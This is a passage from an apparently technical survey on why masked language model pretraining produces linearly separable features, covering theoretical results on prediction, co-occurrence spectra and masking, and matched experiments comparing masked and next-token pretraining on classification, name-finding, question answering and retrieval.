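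The argument does not extend to groups of words. Suppose $z$ is a single number, which is −1 for "clock", 0 for "eat" and 1 for "spoon". The scores $-z-0.5$, $0$ and $z-0.5$ pick the right word every time, but no single cut-off separates the verb from the two nouns, because they lie on either side of it. Classifying parts of speech and measuring manifold capacity with random groupings both require separating groups of words in this way. Hundreds of dimensions leave much more room to separate groups than a line does, but correct word prediction does not guarantee that they separate.

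The argument also applies only to the last vector. Lower layers only have to pass on the information that later layers need, and they can arrange it in any way. The argument doesn't apply to most visible words either, because only 3 per cent of BERT's tokens are both scored and shown as an ordinary word, and half of those show the wrong word.

### From words to parts of speech

If every word had exactly one tag, the probability that a hidden word is a noun would be the sum of the probabilities of all nouns. This sum is linear in the model's predicted probabilities for any text. A model that predicts hidden words perfectly would therefore also predict their tags as well as the context allows, which supports the idea that grammatical classes are a by-product of word prediction. The argument is weaker for words with several tags, such as "close", because the context then has to determine the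 tag as well as the word.

A linear probe reads $z$, however, and not the 30,000 probabilities. In terms of $z$, the log odds of a noun are

$$
\log \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{nouns}} e^{E_v \cdot z + b_v}}{\sum_{v \notin \text{nouns}} e^{E_v \cdot z + b_v}}
$$

and the set of points where this equals zero is usually curved. It is flat in special cases. Suppose that there are only nouns and verbs, that each noun's output vector is a shared noun part $e_N$ plus a part particular to the word, and that each verb's is $e_V$ plus a particular part. If the verbs have the same particular parts and offsets as the nouns, those cancel, and the log odds become $(e_N - e_V)\cdot z$. The line example fails this condition because the nouns' output vectors are −1 and 1 and the verb's is 0, so the nouns share nothing that the verb lacks.

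Whether trained output vectors come close to this condition depends on what training does to them. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that accurate prediction pulls together the output vectors of words that occur in similar contexts. The result covers masked and next-token prediction alike, since "context" can mean the words on both sides or only those to the left. Let $\Gamma$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the contexts of two words, which is 0 if they occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they share none. Let $D$ be the squared distance between their output vectors, $\epsilon$ the model's average prediction error and $p$ the frequency of the rarer word. Then

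$$
\sqrt{1-e^{-cD}} - \sqrt{\epsilon/p} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma} \;\le\; \sqrt{1-e^{-CD}} + \sqrt{\epsilon/p}
$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the model. Nouns tend to fill the same kinds of gap, so they should end up with something in common.

Since $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ always lies between 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees nothing once the model's error $\epsilon$ reaches $p$. An average word in a vocabulary of 30,000 has a frequency of about 0.00003, so the guarantee covers it only if the error is smaller than that. The error can be much larger for very common words such as "the". In Wang's simulation of next-token prediction, which used artificial data with 16 groups of tokens, the distances between groups of output vectors followed the distances between their contexts, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

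### Labels that account for the hidden word

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2021) proves linear readability for labels that may apply to a whole text. It splits each example into a visible part $X_1$ and a hidden part $X_2$. The basic result assumes that the two parts are independent given the label $Y$, so the visible part gives no help in guessing the hidden part beyond what the label already gives.

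Suppose there are two topics, cookery and sport, and the hidden word is "salt" with probability 0.5 in cookery texts and 0.1 in sport texts. Let $q$ be the probability of cookery given the visible words. Under the assumption, the visible words matter only through the topic, so the best prediction for "salt" is

$$
\psi = 0.5\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.4\,q
$$

which gives $q = 2.5\,\psi - 0.25$. The probability $q$ may depend on the visible words in an extremely complicated way, but it is a linear function of the number that the model learned to predict. A prediction of 0.5 means that the text is certainly about cookery, 0.1 that it is certainly about sport, and 0.3 that the two are equally likely. The rule "cookery if $\psi$ is above 0.3" is a flat boundary, and no other rule based on the visible words makes fewer errors.

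For $k$ labels and a hidden part written as a list of numbers, the same step gives

$$
\psi(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x_1)\, \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y=y]
$$

A linear map can recover the label probabilities from $\psi$ if the $k$ averages $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y=y]$ are linearly independent. In the example, a word equally common in both topics would make $\psi$ constant and therefore useless. A third topic in which "salt" has probability 0.3 would also make $\psi$ ambiguous, since a prediction of 0.3 could come from the third topic or from uncertainty between the other two. Predicting many different words helps because $\psi$ is unlikely to be ambiguous for all of them.

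Lee and colleagues also show why this reduces the number of labels needed. With perfect pretraining, the error from fitting the linear rule is roughly proportional to $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, and does not depend on the size of the network.

### When the label does not account for everything

Lee and colleagues say that exact independence rarely holds in practice, and parts of speech show why. Knowing that the missing word in "The grandfather [MASK] struck noon" is a noun does not make the visible words useless, since they also point to "clock". Their main theorem therefore relaxes the assumption in two ways. Other unlabelled variables $Z$, such as the subject of the sentence, may join the label in accounting for the hidden part. Some dependence may also remain. With $\bar{Y}$ standing for the label and $Z$ together, they measure it by

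$$
\epsilon_{CI}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid \bar{Y}] \,\big|\, X_1\big] \big\rVert^2
$$

This is the squared difference between the best prediction and the best one that works only through $\bar{Y}$. The error on the later task is then at most about

$$
\sigma^2 \frac{d_2}{n} + \frac{\epsilon_{CI}^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{\epsilon_{pre}^2}{\beta^2}
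$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $d_2$ the length of the hidden part's vector, and $\epsilon_{pre}$ the shortfall of the trained network against the best possible prediction. The number $\beta$ is larger the more strongly the hidden part reflects the label.

In the "salt" example, if some turn of phrase unrelated to the topic moves the prediction up or down by 0.1, the rule $2.5\,\psi - 0.25$ returns $q$ plus or minus 0.25. The squared dependence of 0.01 becomes a squared error of 0.0625 because it is multiplied by the square of the slope, 2.5, which corresponds to $1/\beta$. If "salt" had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 in the two topics, the slope would be 10 and the error would be 1, the full range of a probability. The rule therefore magnifies departures from independence most when the word barely distinguishes the labels.

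Putting enough into $Z$ might remove the dependence altogether, but the theorem limits how many values $Z$ can take. The hidden part must be able to distinguish every combination of label and $Z$, so there can be at most $d_2$ combinations. With one hidden word, BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 and 33 tags, $Z$ could take at most about 900 values.

Independence does hold in a topic model, a simple account of text in which each document has its own mixture of topics and each word is drawn independently from that mixture. If a network first learns to predict the word counts of a document's second half from its first half, the number of labelled examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of topics. Topic models ignore word order, so this example supports the theory for subject matter but hardly for grammar.

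In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the error grew linearly with the number of labels and with $\epsilon_{CI}$, as the theorem predicts. They also trained a network to fill in the faces in yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, froze it, and dated the photographs from its output. With limited labels, this worked better than learning to date the photographs directly from the visible parts. They describe approximate independence as a sufficient condition only, so a prediction task might help for other reasons.

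The theorem differs from a probe on BERT in two ways. First, its linear rule uses the predicted probabilities, whereas a probe uses the vector from which softmax computes them. With a single yes-or-no word this does not matter, since a probability above 0.3 is the same as a score above −0.85. With a larger vocabulary, a rule such as "salt and pepper together have a probability above one half" is linear in the probabilities but not in the scores. Second, the main theorem gives the classifier only the visible part of the text, which resembles using the hidden state at a [MASK], whereas people usually classify complete texts. Lee and colleagues cover complete texts in an extension.

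### A table of contexts and words

Zhang and colleagues compare masked and next-token training directly. They imagine a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every word, where each cell holds the probability $A_{X,v}$ that context $X$ and target word $v$ occur together. They divide each cell by the square root of its row total times its column total to get the normalised table $\bar{A}$. Next-token and masked training produce different tables from the same text because they pair contexts with targets differently.

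The proof replaces the usual loss with a substitute called the spectral loss. It rewards a high score for a true pair of context and word, and penalises the squared score of a random pair:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{SL} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(X, X^+)\,] + \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(X, X^-)^2\,]
$$

Here $s$ is the network's score, $X^+$ is the word that goes with the context, and $X^-$ is a word drawn independently of it. Minimising this loss is equivalent to approximating $\bar{A}$ by a product $F W^\top$, where $F$ has a row of $t$ numbers for each context and $W$ has a row of $t$ numbers for each word. By the Eckart–Young theorem (1936), the best approximation keeps only the $t$ largest singular values of $\bar{A}$. The learned features are therefore the top $t$ left singular vectors of $\bar{A}$, up to an invertible linear map that a linear classifier can undo.

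The singular values of the normalised table measure how strongly contexts are associated with particular words. Suppose there are two equally common contexts and the words are "noon" and "midnight". If each context always goes with its own word, the normalised table is the identity matrix and both singular values are 1. If each context goes with its own word three times in four, they are 1 and 0.5, and if it goes with both words equally often, they are 1 and 0. A second value close to 1 indicates two nearly separate groups of contexts and words.

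Their bound on the error of a linear classifier is

$$
\text{error} \;\le\; c_1 \sum_{j > t} \sigma_j^4 + c_2\,\alpha
$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the $j$-th largest singular value, $\alpha$ is the probability that a context and its target have different labels, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. A network with $t$ numbers per context loses little if the discarded singular values are small. This happens when contexts with the same label share many targets.

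### The toy theorem

To compare the two objectives, Zhang and colleagues work out the singular values for an artificial language. Each text belongs to one of $r$ classes and has $s$ tokens. At every position, the token comes at random from a small set reserved for that class and that position, so no word ever occurs in two positions or two classes. Both objectives then have $r$ singular values of 1, one for each class, and $r(s-1)$ further non-zero values. For next-token prediction these are also 1. For a masked model that hides a share $\rho$ of the tokens they are

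$$
\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-\rho)}{s\rho\,(s-1)}}
$$

The number of visible tokens is on top, and the number of hidden tokens times $s-1$ below. For texts of 20 tokens this gives:

| Objective | Hidden tokens | Further singular values | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | | 1 | 1 |
| Masking at 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Masking at 15% | 3 | 0.55 | 0.089 |
| Masking at 40% | 8 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
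| Masking at 95% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.000008 |

With two classes and a network that represents each context with 10 numbers, 30 non-zero singular values are left unused. The sum in the bound is then 30 for next-token prediction, 2.7 for masking at 15 per cent and 0.2 for masking at 40 per cent.

The row for one hidden token shows that the advantage comes from pairing each context with several targets. In next-token prediction, each prefix is paired with only one target position, the one that follows. Because words never change position in this language, prefixes of different lengths share no targets, and the table splits into $s$ disconnected islands per class. Hiding one token leaves the same problem, since the 19 visible tokens are always paired with the one missing position, so the two objectives tie. Hiding three tokens pairs each visible context with three different targets, which connects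 the islands. Seeing the words on the right doesn't help, because any visible word already reveals the class.

In the same table, the best choice is to hide nearly every word, because a single remaining word is enough to identify the class in the toy language. In real text, one word out of 20 gives little information about the rest. The advantage also vanishes if the network has at least $rs$ numbers per context, 40 in this example, since no singular value is then left over. The theorem compares only upper limits on the error. A masked model has the lower limit, but this does not prove that it has the lower error, particularly in a language where any one word is enough to classify the text perfectly.

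Extending the argument from the toy language to real text depends on two assumptions. The first is that the spectral loss, which Zhang and colleagues use to simplify the analysis, behaves like the cross-entropy loss used in practice. The second is that $\alpha$ is negligible. This may be reasonable when the classes are topics and the hidden word is "oven", but "the" and "of" occur in texts on every topic and are among the most frequent targets.

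### Tests of the co-occurrence theory

Zhang and colleagues begin with the GLUE benchmark, where the masked model, BERT-large, scored 80.5 and the next-token model, GPT-2 medium, scored 72.8. The models are similar in size, with 340 and 345 million weights, but they differ in training text, in the direction of attention and in BERT's second training task. The gap needs explaining, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the variety of targets.

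Their comparison of connectivity is better controlled. They trained networks of the same scale with each objective on part of the Pile, a large mixed text collection, then took 8,000 output features from each network and compared the largest inner products between pairs. The masked model's were clearly higher, which they interpreted as stronger links between texts. But they compared only the top 100,000 of about 32 million pairs, and inner products also grow when vectors are longer or share a common component, so the measure is an uncertain proxy for the singular values.

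The most informative test changes the next-token objective. If variety of targets matters, a next-token model should improve when it must predict more than one position from the same prefix. Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-layer network to predict a token chosen from the next two instead of always the next one. After fine-tuning, the average GLUE score rose from 74.1 to 76.0, and the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical rose from 30.9 to 34.2. The score for film-review sentiment fell from 90.3 to 89.9. The theorem concerns frozen features, which the team tested only on images. There, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 56.2 to 59.4 per cent on the larger of two datasets. Choosing the target from the next three positions gave 59.6 and from the next four 58.8, so adding variety soon stopped helping.

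The gain on GLUE is a quarter of the gap between GPT-2 and BERT, about what one would expect if variety of targets were one of several causes. Another possible cause, which the toy theorem leaves out, is that BERT sees the text on both sides of a hidden word.

### Recovering the states behind a text

A harder question is whether the best predictor is enough to identify the process that generated the text. *Masked prediction tasks* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) studies this for hidden Markov models. In these models, a hidden state changes from one position to the next with fixed probabilities, and each state produces tokens with its own fixed probabilities. Early part-of-speech taggers used such models, with the tags as states.

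Predicting one token from another is not enough to tell every pair of models apart. Suppose there are two states and two words, and each state has its own preferred word. In model A, a state always produces its preferred word, and the state stays the same from one position to the next with probability 0.66. In model B, a state produces its preferred word nine times in ten and stays the same with probability 0.75. The second word matches the first with probability 0.66 in both models, so the best predictor is the same for both. Predicting the third word from the first would distinguish them, because those words match 55 per cent of the time in model A and 58 per cent in model B. But Liu and colleagues consider one-to-one predictions among three neighbouring tokens, forwards and backwards, and prove that other pairs of models agree on all of them.

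Under mild conditions, predicting two tokens jointly from a third determines the model, because the predictions form a three-way array that usually has only one decomposition into components. Predicting one token from another may not be enough, because those predictions come from a product of matrices, and different matrices can have the same product. It is enough, however, if the tokens are continuous vectors scattered around a mean for each state, as in some models of sound.

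A hidden Markov model also satisfies Lee and colleagues' assumption exactly, with the state as the label, because a token depends on the rest of the text only through its own state. In the example, if a word is predicted with probability 0.66, that word's preferred state has probability 0.66 in model A and $(0.66-0.1)/0.8 = 0.70$ in model B. The state's probability is linear in the prediction in both models, and a few labelled examples are enough to find the slope and offset, which differ between them. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the predictor alone does not determine the model.

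BERT predicts each hidden word from many visible ones, whereas Liu and colleagues' results cover prediction from a single visible token. BERT's task is also more limited than the one in their theorems in one respect, because it scores hidden words one at a time and never jointly, even when it hides several. Their proofs assume a perfect predictor, a squared loss and unlimited data.

### What masking adds to reconstruction

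*The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) explains why a linear network with a single internal unit should learn more from predicting hidden inputs than from copying visible ones. In the paper's artificial data, every number in an example faintly reflects one shared factor and also contains its own noise, which is stronger in some numbers than in others. The later task is to predict the sign of the shared factor.

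Suppose an example has three numbers. The first two both equal the shared factor, with a variance of 1, and the third is pure noise with a variance of 10. A network that has to compress the example into one number and reconstruct it from that should keep the third, since losing it costs the most. This is what principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the direction of greatest variance, would do. If the network has to predict hidden numbers from visible ones, the third is worthless because nothing predicts it, whereas each of the others predicts its twin. For a direction $r$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the rewards in the two objectives are

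$$
\text{full reconstruction: } r^\top \Sigma\, r
\qquad
\text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top (\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r
$$

Masking removes the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which holds each number's own variance. In the example, the noise direction scores 10 under full reconstruction and the shared direction scores 2. Under masking, the scores are 0 and 1, each multiplied by $\rho(1-\rho)$.

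For high-dimensional data with uneven noise, Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that the masked network finds a direction related to the shared factor once the number of examples exceeds a fixed multiple of the number of dimensions. Under further conditions on the noise, PCA fails however large that fixed multiple is. Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, reach a compatible conclusion from another linear model, in which masking hardly helps unless the hidden features depend on the visible ones. They add that their model cannot represent next-token prediction. Neither result therefore shows a difference between masking and next-token prediction, because a next-token model cannot copy its target either.

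The classifier in this theory reads complete examples, just as BERT reads unmasked text when people use it. Moving from masked to complete examples is easy in the theory because the linear network applies the same weights to each number whether or not others are missing. BERT treats a [MASK] and a visible word very differently, so what it learns at masked positions does not necessarily carry over to its hidden states at visible words.

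### Fresh masks and repeated masks

The same theory predicts a benefit from hiding different words each time the network sees a text. Suppose each example comes with $K$ fixed masks that the program reuses. When the shared factor is weak, the number of examples needed before the network starts to find it is proportional to

$$
1 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)} - 1\right)
$$

This formula comes from a replica calculation, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. At BERT's masking rate of 15 per cent, using one mask per example requires 3.9 times as many examples as using fresh masks, and using ten masks requires 1.3 times as many. At a rate of 50 per cent, one mask requires twice as many examples as fresh masks, and ten masks require 1.1 times as many.

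Medina Moreira and colleagues tried this on a medium-sized BERT, always replacing hidden words with [MASK]. Over three pretraining seeds, the average GLUE score was 62.7 with one masking pattern per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with a new pattern each time. Scores rose in that order on seven of the eight tasks. Most of the gain came from the first ten patterns, as in the formula, although GLUE scores and numbers of examples are different quantities. RoBERTa's developers had earlier found little benefit from using a new pattern each time, but their baseline already had ten patterns per text.

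This agrees with the toy theorem about variety of targets. In both theories, the network learns more when the same text yields more distinct prediction problems, and a next-token model could in principle get some of the benefit by other means.

### What a masked loss cannot detect

Cai and Shi (2026) show in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that a model can predict hidden words almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the texts as a whole. Suppose half of a collection is code and half prose, but a model believes that nine texts in ten are prose. With no words visible, this mistake adds 0.51 to its loss. If the visible words put the true odds at 999 to 1 in favour of code, the model's wrong proportions divide those odds by nine, giving 111 to 1. The model is still nearly certain that the text is code, so the mistake adds only about 0.006 to its loss.

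They prove that the extra loss lies between two constant multiples of the error in the proportions times the uncertainty about the kind of text that remains after the model has seen the visible words, averaged over all masks. If a large enough visible part determines the kind of text, this uncertainty shrinks exponentially with the amount of visible text. BERT always sees about 85 per cent of the tokens, so errors in the proportions can have little effect on its loss. Training that sometimes hides nearly all the tokens, as masked diffusion models do, makes these errors matter to the loss again. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with varied masking rates fit this. On the Pile, a model trained at rates between 15 and 30 per cent had a perplexity (a measure of surprise at the text, lower being better) of 45.1, against 59.6 for a fixed rate of 15 per cent and 50.2 for 30.

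Cai and Shi study how to recover the distribution of texts, not features, so their result is less worrying for separability than it sounds. The loss is insensitive to the proportions of the different kinds of text because the context identifies the kind so clearly, and a classifier learns the proportions from its own labelled examples. This insensitivity matters much more for a model that has to generate text.

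In images, the choice of hidden region can matter a great deal. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, examined networks that predict their own internal representation of a hidden part of a picture. If the hidden part is scattered patches or thin strips, smooth interpolation from the surroundings can fill in much of it, so training does little to make the network represent objects. In their runs, a linear probe on the frozen features reached 64.3 per cent accuracy after training with four hidden blocks, 40.8 after random patches and 40.3 after strips of the same total area.

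Xie and Alanwar's account probably carries over to BERT only in part. They found that the choice of mask changed the probe's score by 25 points when the target was the network's changing representation, but by only 7 when the target was the pixels themselves. When the target was a fixed, pretrained network's representation, random patches and blocks scored within 1.5 points of each other. BERT's targets are words, which training cannot change, so BERT cannot make its task easier by altering them. Xie and Alanwar also report a third kind of data, besides images and video, for which their account fails.

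### The path through the layers

These theorems all treat the network as a single function from a context to a prediction or a final vector, but the finding they are supposed to explain is about the layers in between. The training loss alone does not determine what happens in those layers. Suppose a six-layer network predicts hidden words perfectly. One can add six layers that pass their input on unchanged, either before the original six or after them. Both 12-layer networks make the same predictions and have the same loss, but separability at the [MASK] positions stays flat for six layers and then rises if the added layers come first, and rises and then stays flat if they come last. A proof that separability must rise steadily would therefore need premises about the architecture or the training procedure as well as the objective.

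Wang comes closest to supplying some. In that theory the network applies one block of weights over and over, and the ideal representation is a fixed point, which the right block would leave unchanged. If each application shrinks distances by a factor $\kappa$ below 1, and $\delta$ measures how imperfectly a single block can do its job, the error after $L$ applications is at most

$$
\kappa^{L} \times (\text{initial error}) + \text{a floor of order } \frac{\delta}{1-\kappa}
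$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an initial error of 1 falls to about 0.27 after two applications and levels off near 0.02 within ten. In the simulation, a block of 4,112 weights brought the representation closer to its best value each time it was applied.

BERT's layers each have their own weights, and nobody has shown that they shrink distances in this way. ALBERT, one of the models in the 2020 study of capacity, reuses the same weights at every layer, so it would be a natural model for testing the theory. But the result would still apply only to positions where the network has to predict a hidden token. No theorem explains why capacity falls with depth at visible words.

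Evidence from a larger model also suggests that a simple mechanism will not be enough. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined Pythia-6.9B, a next-token model, for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. The signal gradually became linearly readable across many layers. The researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside each layer, produced the separation in this model, and they think additional or different mechanisms are probably involved.

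## Masked against next-token pretraining on real tasks

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the broadest matched comparison of masked and next-token training. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion weights. Models of the same size had the same architecture, and all trained on the same English web text in the same order. A full run took 42,000 steps of about 2.4 million tokens each, or 100 billion tokens in total.

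The basic comparison uses fifteen models, five at each size. One of the five was trained on next-token prediction and the other four on MLM, each with a different share of the tokens masked (20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent). The remaining 23 models combine the two objectives or vary the length of training.

The team then fine-tuned the models on twelve datasets, three of each type:

- text classification, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews
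- token labelling, which here always means finding names in a text
- question answering, where the model marks the answer in a passage
- retrieval, where it ranks documents by how well they match a search query

Each fine-tuning run lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples. All models attended in both directions during fine-tuning, including those that had been pretrained on next-token prediction with left-to-right attention. With repeats over learning rates and five random seeds, there were over 15,000 runs.

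### Scores by type of task

The table averages the three datasets of each type. The masked models shown hid 40 per cent of tokens.

| Task type | Masked, 210M | Next-token, 210M | Masked, 610M | Next-token, 610M | Masked, 1B | Next-token, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
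| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Masked models outperform next-token models on every task except named entity recognition. As model size increases, their lead on classification grows from about 2 points to 5.5, while their lead on retrieval shrinks to 1.3 points in the largest models.

Much of the gap in classification comes from MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At 1 billion weights, the masked model scored 84.4 on MNLI and the next-token model 71.9, but on film reviews they scored 92.9 and 92.5. Much of the gap in question answering comes from ReCoRD, where the model picks the name that completes a statement about a passage. The masked model scored 56.0 and the next-token model 4.9. A score of 4.9 means that the next-token model hardly learned the task in fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of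 how far the two models' features differ. Without ReCoRD, the gap in question answering at this size falls from 25.8 points to 13.2.

On retrieval, the largest next-token model scored slightly higher on questions typed into Google (88.7 against 87.9) and lower mainly on long documents (56.5 against 60.5).

At 610 million weights, the next-token model scores half a point higher on names than the masked model, a lead that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues call substantial. But the lead depends on the masking ratio. A masked model of the same size that hid 20 per cent of tokens scored 92.8, level with the next-token model's 92.7.

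### The early lead of next-token models

Early in training, the next-token model was ahead on all four types of task. The masked model caught up on classification and question answering around step 10,000 and on retrieval by step 20,000, but it never caught up on names at the 40 per cent ratio.

A likely reason is that a next-token model predicts every token it reads, whereas these masked models predicted only 40 per cent of them. The scores at intermediate checkpoints allow a rough check, because a model that hides 40 per cent of tokens has made as many predictions after 5,000 steps as a next-token model has after 2,000.

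| 610M models | Masked, 5,000 steps | Next-token, 5,000 steps | Next-token, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 11.9 billion | 11.9 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Tokens predicted | 4.7 billion | 11.9 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Classification | 72.5 | 78.6 | 73.6 |
| Names | 89.4 | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Question answering | 27.9 | 34.3 | 26.9 |
| Retrieval | 54.5 | 65.2 | 47.8 |

After the same number of predictions, the two models score within about 1 point of each other on three types of task, and the masked model is well ahead on retrieval. Most of the next-token model's early lead therefore seems to come from making more predictions. This comparison is rough because the masked model had read 2.5 times as much text, and the next-token model had only just finished warm-up, when the learning rate rises.

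The next-token model then levelled off. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, its question-answering average rose from 40.8 to 42.0, while the masked model's rose from 48.4 to 57.9.

### The masking ratio

BERT's masking rate of 15 per cent went largely unquestioned for years. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that 40 per cent worked better for models of BERT-large's size, and that larger models should use a higher rate. A model trained with 80 per cent masking still kept 95 per cent of its fine-tuned performance and most of its accuracy on linguistic probes. They argue that a higher rate has two separate effects, making each prediction harder and giving the network more predictions to learn from.

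The later, larger experiment supports part of this. The table shows the best of the four ratios for each type of task, with its score.

| Task type | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 30% (85.1) | 20% (87.6) | 40% (88.2) |
| Names | 30% (92.2) | 20% (92.8) | 50% (92.9) |
| Question answering | 20% (51.7) | 20% (65.0) | 40% (70.3) |
| Retrieval | 50% (77.0) | 50% (79.6) | 50% (82.0) |

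The largest models work best with higher masking ratios, but retrieval is the only one of the four task types where the highest ratio is best at every model size. The co-occurrence theorem therefore matches only retrieval, since masking nearly every word helps in its toy language.

Some of the variation is probably chance. At 1 billion weights, the question-answering average was 68.4 at 20 per cent masking, 62.0 at 30 per cent and 70.3 at 40 per cent. The 30 per cent models also had the lowest classification scores at both larger sizes. There is no obvious reason for 30 per cent to be worse than both 20 and 40. Each ratio had only one pretraining run per size, and the five seeds vary only the fine-tuning, so an unlucky pretraining run would lower the scores on several tasks at once. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also mention variation between pretraining runs, and leave the dip as an open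 question. Differences of a point or less between ratios are too small to rely on.

### Next-token training first, then masking

If a network learns faster at first from next-token prediction but learns more in the end from masking, it might do best training on next-token prediction first and then on masking. The team tested this on a network with 610 million weights, dividing the 42,000 training steps between the two methods in different proportions.

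| Next-token steps, then masked steps | Classification | Names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000, then 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000, then 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000, then 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000, then 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Training with next-token prediction for about the first quarter and masking for the rest beat masking alone on every type of task. But the masked runs in this table used a 40 per cent masking ratio, which was not the best at this size. Against the best masked model for each task, the lead shrinks to 2.8 points on question answering and about 0.3 on the others. The benefit on retrieval was much larger with less training, raising the score from 69.9 to 74.9 when training lasted 12,000 steps in total.

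The team also gave each finished model another 22,000 steps of masked training. The model that began with next-token training then overtook the one trained only with masking, both on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and on names (92.7 against 92.1). It drew level on retrieval and stayed about a point behind on question answering. They also report that starting with next-token training makes a model less sensitive to the masking ratio, which is unsurprising because only 2,000 of the 42,000 steps in that test used masking.

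*Seq vs Seq* disputes the advantage of switching from next-token to masked training. It compares matched pairs of masked and next-token models, with 17 million to 1 billion weights, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. On MNLI, a masked model with 150 million weights scored 89.2, while a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. A further 50 billion tokens of masked training hardly changed the next-token models' MNLI scores. It improved retrieval much more, but at 400 million weights the converted model scored 41.4, still below the 42.2 of the model trained with masking from the start. *Seq vs Seq* attributes the opposite result to the small budget of 100 billion tokens, where it still matters that next-token training makes more predictions.

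Besides their budgets, the two experiments differ in the balance between next-token and masked training. In *Seq vs Seq*, the masked phase was about 2.5 per cent of the training and hid 15 per cent of tokens, giving 7.5 billion masked predictions. The 22,000 extra steps in the other study gave about 21 billion, after a next-token phase one twentieth as long as the one in *Seq vs Seq*. Neither team tried a short next-token phase followed by nearly 2 trillion tokens of masking, so the disagreement is unresolved for long training runs.

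A next-token phase can also help a model that has already finished masked pretraining. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted a French masked model to medical text. One copy continued masked training for 11 billion tokens. The other had 10 billion tokens of next-token training and then 1 billion of masked training. Average F1 over eight tasks was 58.9 for the first copy and 61.6 for the second. In English the gain was only 0.3 to 0.8 points, possibly because the original English model had already seen medical text. Freezing the bottom eight layers during the next-token phase lowered the French score to 59.3, which is not distinguishable from masked training alone. Freezing the next seven layers instead left it at 61.2.

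### Objective or two-way attention

In the 38 models, the loss and the direction of attention change together. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) varies them separately. Its networks have about 5 billion weights (11 billion for encoder-decoder models), and each was trained on 168 billion tokens. The masked objective removes short spans of text and trains the network to generate them.

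Immediately after pretraining, a left-to-right next-token model was best at answering prompts, with an average accuracy of 44.2 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent for guessing. After fine-tuning on many tasks at once, the best models were those pretrained on the masked objective with two-way attention over their input. A left-to-right network trained on the same masked objective did much worse, so the masked loss is not enough by itself.

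Wang and colleagues found that letting a next-token model attend in both directions only during fine-tuning did not meaningfully change its scores. Masked training on 51 billion tokens before fine-tuning did raise them. Starting from a next-token model also let a network reach a given masked loss with 30 per cent of the tokens needed when training from scratch, an early sign of the benefit that later appeared in the sequential runs.

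BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, studied the same switch in much larger next-token models. They first let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They then trained the models briefly on masked next-token prediction, in which the model predicts a masked token from the hidden state at the previous position. Finally, they used contrastive training, which pulls together two vectors for the same sentence and pushes apart vectors for different sentences. The table shows average scores on 56 datasets, without any labelled training data.

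| Model | Left-to-right attention | Two-way, no training | After masked next-token training | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

Switching Llama 3 to two-way attention without training made its vectors much worse, but 1,000 steps of masked next-token training then made them better than the originals. Mistral's vectors improved with two-way attention even before this training. BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers had used some two-way attention in pretraining, but they could not confirm this.

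The advantage on classification and question answering thus seems to belong to the combination of a fill-in loss and two-way attention, learned together.

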